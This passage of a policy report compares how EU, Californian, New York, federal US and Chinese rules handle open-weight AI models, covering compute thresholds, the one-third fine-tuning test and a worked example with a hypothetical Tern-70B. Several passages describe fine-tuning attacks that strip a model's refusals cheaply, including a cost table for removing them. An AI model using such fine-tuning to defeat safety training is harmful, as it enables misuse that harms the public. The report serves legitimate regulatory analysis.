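where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens it trained on. For every token, each of those weights takes part in about two operations to make a prediction and about four more to compute the gradient.

The EU's main threshold is 10²⁵ training operations, and the American ones are 10²⁶. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so it exceeds only the EU threshold. DeepSeek trained V3, the base of its R1 model, on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion weights active at a time, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. R1 probably exceeds none of these thresholds, although it was close to the best models of its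 time.

| Rule | Who it covers | What the public gets | What the government gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, open-source exemption | General-purpose models without systemic risk | A summary of the training data | Answers to requests for information |
| EU, systemic risk | Models presumed dangerous above 10²⁵ operations, or chosen by the European Commission | The same summary, and sometimes a summary of the risk assessment | Notification, documentation and reports of serious incidents |
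| California, all frontier developers | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | A short transparency report for each new model | Reports of critical safety incidents |
| California, large frontier developers | The same developers, if yearly revenue is above $500 million | A safety framework, and risk assessment results in each report | The above, and summaries of risks from the company's own use of its models |

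Training computation is a convenient trigger because it is easy to estimate before a model exists. But better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable each year. The Commission can partly correct for this by designating a model that falls below the threshold.

### The European Union's open-source exemption

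The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on a model's provider, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market. The European Commission considers a model general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can either generate language or turn text into images or video. Providers of such models must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

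A provider is exempt from the first two duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the model's weights and information about its design and use. According to PPC Land, a digital marketing news site, the licence must let people use, change and share the model without commercial restrictions. A provider loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use or if it collects personal data in return for access, unless it collects the data only for security.

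Neither of the remaining duties concerns misuse, so the developer of an exempt model can comply without describing threats, safeguards or what it would take to remove those safeguards. The exemption also removes the duty to inform companies that build on the model, presumably because the EU assumes that anyone can learn about an open model by examining it. Examining a model reveals its design, but a hosting company would have to run its own tests to find out how easily the safeguards fail.

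The exemption ends if a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training the model took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, though it can argue that its model is not dangerous enough to qualify. The developer must also test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, and report serious incidents.

### What the Code of Practice adds

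The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way for developers to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign has to show by other means that it complies with the AI Act.

The Code's safety chapter requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. Signatories should take their release plans into account and use safeguards robust enough to withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks. Testers should also be as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it.

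A developer of open-weight models could hardly meet that standard by testing only the released version. OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss is the kind of evidence the Code seems to call for, but the Code doesn't set a number of training steps, a budget or a pass mark. It lists delaying the publication of weights as a possible mitigation, so staged release can help developers comply.

Most of the results go to the Commission's AI Office. The Code asks developers to publish summaries of their safety framework and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. An open-weight model should easily meet that condition, since outsiders have to run the filters and respond to abuse, but the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

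The most clearly documented misuse of open models, making sexual images of real people, is not one of the four named risks. Most open image generators are also trained with far fewer than 10²⁵ operations, so their developers would not have to assess systemic risk unless the Commission designated the models as posing it.

### Enforcement in the EU

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. This extension covers DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, but not gpt-oss, released three days after the duties began.

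The Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These orders are most useful before release, because a recall cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded.

*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reported that, by October 2026, people were increasingly asking whether Europe's regulators had the resources to enforce the Act. An understaffed office might check that a company has filed a report but be unable to repeat the company's tests. Any laboratory can do some of this work for open-weight models by downloading the model and comparing its own test results with the developer's, if the developer has published them.

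### When a fine-tuner becomes responsible

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become a provider under the AI Act, but only if the change is very large. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the modification must use more than a third of the computing used to train the original model, a test that comes from the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

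*EU Commission* (2025), a summary of the guidelines by the law firm Orrick, adds that the one-third test is indicative and applies only to developers other than the original one. If the original developer keeps training its model, the result counts as the same model, however much computing the extra training uses.

The test spares a hospital that adapts a model for its letters from writing documentation meant for a large AI company. But it measures the effort put into a change, and undoing most of Llama-2's safety training took only a few dozen examples. Someone who does this and publishes the modified model has no duty under these rules to warn anyone, although other laws may apply to what people do with it.

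Victims may also struggle to establish who should pay for harm. The EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made some claims easier to prove. In Jahangir's interview, the European lawmaker Brando Benifei discussed the gaps this left and how hard it is to assign responsibility when several companies contribute to an AI product.

### California's framework and transparency report

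California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models, including open-weight models, that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that this total includes fine-tuning and other material changes after the first training run.

Every covered developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report states the model's intended uses, the languages and types of output it supports, any general restrictions on use, and how to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can put all this in a model card.

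A large developer must also publish a framework that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities, decides whether its mitigations are adequate and uses outside assessors. It must update the framework every year, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025). Companies may choose their own thresholds under the law, but they must publish their approach and follow it. OpenAI's refusal to disclose what "High" capability meant for gpt-oss would be harder to defend under such a rule, though a company could still describe its thresholds in general terms.

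The Act does not explicitly say that a risk assessment must cover fine-tuning by others, but its definitions suggest that it must. In the text published by the legal database Counsel Stack, to "deploy" a model includes making it available to a third party for modification. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of, for example, contributing to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage. Someone will almost certainly remove the refusals from a popular open-weight model, so an assessment that ignored this would omit a foreseeable result of deployment.

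A developer could still try to comply with much less, because the law does not specify a fine-tuning test or a type of attacker. To challenge a weak assessment, the state would have to argue that the developer broke its own framework, misled the public or overlooked a risk the law required it to consider.

The Act also limits how far developers can rely on marginal risk. Its definition excludes information that the public can already get in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained model that can do many tasks). A developer can therefore discount information found in a textbook, but not information that is available just because another company's open model provides it. This partly addresses the worry that each open release makes the next one easier to justify.

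A California Legislature analysis explains that developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. These include unauthorised changes to a model's weights that lead to death or injury. If the licence lets anyone modify the model, removing its refusals may not count as unauthorised. The developer would still have to report catastrophic harm, but not an ordinary fraud or a sexual image made with a modified copy.

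### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Polk describes two tiers of duties. The heavier tier applies to large frontier developers, which must publish and follow a framework for managing risk. Developers must also file disclosures and report safety incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

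Amendments signed in March 2026 brought the law close to California's. They also gave New York's Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department might therefore be able to specify what an assessment of open weights should contain without a new law.

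The Future of Privacy Forum notes that an earlier version of the New York bill counted harm only if the harm was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, a narrower standard than California's. That standard would have suited developers of open-weight models better, since they could have argued that a biological attack using a modified copy was foreseeable but not probable.

Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes it and the other two laws as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

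### Federal bills in December 2026

The US Congress has not passed a comparable law, but it was considering three bills in early December. The clearest on open weights is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its July 2026 text gives publishing weights as an example of a "substantial modification" if doing so calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer would have to publish a report on the change before or at release.

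This would close a gap in staged release. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service before it published the weights. Under the July text, a company that released a model above 10²⁶ operations this way could not rely on its report for the hosted version when it published the weights. But the text does not explicitly require the new assessment to include fine-tuning. A new official in the Commerce Department would set the criteria for a substantial modification.

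That official could also raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If algorithms keep improving, a dangerous open-weight model might take fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and the official could not use that provision to cover it.

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes emergency orders that could suspend a model's development or deployment if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Provisional orders would last 45 days and final orders 90 days, with renewal possible. The July version would also have stopped states from adding similar duties.

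Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none of the three bills would now override stronger state laws, and that FRONTIER still sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and therefore before anyone can download its weights.

The bipartisan draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, set safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency as parts of the bill. Hashim and colleagues say the draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.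 It is less clear whether this would cover cases where a criminal retrains a model and it does what the criminal intends. Most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months, and several generations of open-weight models could come out in that time.

The White House has acted without a new law. In June, Roll Call (2026) reported on an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. In July the administration considered limiting open-weight models, according to Masnick, who edits the technology site Techdirt. Most of the industry opposed the idea in an open letter organised by Nvidia. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, and Anthropic did not sign.

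### American guidance

Two earlier US documents deal with open weights more directly, but neither binds developers. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy, recommended that the government monitor the risks of open weights but not restrict them for now. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It wanted the government to collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs, and be ready to act.

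The NTIA based its advice on marginal risk and on the models of 2024. It wanted the government to watch for evidence like Lee's attacks on Firefox and the tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This evidence makes it harder to cite the 2024 report as proof that the risk is small, but it does not settle whether restrictions would work, especially since so many of the leading open models come from China.

The same month, the standards institute NIST published AI 800-1, a draft guide to managing misuse. Under the draft, developers should anticipate misuse, plan how to manage it, protect weights from theft, measure the risk, decide before release whether it is acceptable, respond to misuse afterwards, and be open about these steps. NIST issued a second draft in January 2025 with more on marginal risk, open models and the other companies in the supply chain.

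Those additions were useful because the advice on responding to misuse and protecting weights from theft is poorly suited to open-weight models. The advice on anticipating and measuring misuse, however, applies equally to open and closed models.

### China

Many of the most capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies, but China's main rules on generative AI concern services. The Interim Measures of 2023 apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. If a service can influence public opinion, the company needs a security assessment and must register its algorithms with the authorities. The measures do not cover generative AI that a company researches or develops but has not offered to the public there.

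A company that runs a chatbot in China must meet these duties whether or not it also publishes the weights. The rules apply less clearly when a company uploads a model for foreign users to run themselves, because the company is not operating the service. The security assessment focuses largely on a service's outputs, including political content, so passing it is not evidence that the model's refusals withstand fine-tuning.

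Official guidance addresses the risks of open models more directly than the law does. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, warns that faults in an open model can spread to the models built on it and that criminals can use open models to make malicious ones. The framework is not law and does not require a public report on either danger.

### A model just below a threshold

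Suppose the developer of Tern-70B, the hypothetical open-weight model, trained it on about 21 trillion tokens. By the formula above, training took about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, 10% below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If the model's licence qualifies as open source, the developer must publish only a summary of the training data, but must also have a copyright policy.

A third party that then modifies the model would become a provider under the one-third test only if it used more than 3 × 10²⁴ operations to do so. The second row of the table assumes that a graphics processor costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

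| What the third party does | Operations added | Share of original training | New total | Does the third party become a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes refusals with 100 examples of 500 tokens each | 2.1 × 10¹⁶ | Less than a millionth of 1% | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Spends $1 million on training in a dangerous skill | 7.2 × 10²³ | 8% | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Retrains the model heavily for general use | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 22% | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | No, although the total is above 10²⁵ |
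| Retrains it even more heavily | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 39% | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | Yes, and the model is presumably above the line for systemic risk |

In the third row, the new model's training compute exceeds the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but under the guidelines' test nobody has to assess it. The third party used too little compute to become a provider, and the original developer did not make the change. If the original developer had done the same training, its model would have exceeded the threshold and lost the exemption. The Commission could still designate the model as a systemic risk, but it would first have to find out that the model existed.

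None of the four versions comes near California's threshold. A model ten times larger would come close, at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and a third party that added 2 × 10²⁵ would bring the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶, just over the threshold. California defines a frontier developer by how much computing that developer used, so on the most natural reading neither the original developer nor the third party qualifies. A court might decide otherwise, because the Act also counts later fine-tuning towards a model's total.

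The larger model would be well above the EU's threshold from the start. Its developer would have to assess the systemic risk before release and, under the Code of Practice, consider fine-tuning attacks. Among copies of the original Tern-70B, the one in the second row is most likely to cause severe harm. Whoever made that copy would not have to notify the Commission or California, and the original developer would not have to publish whether such training works.
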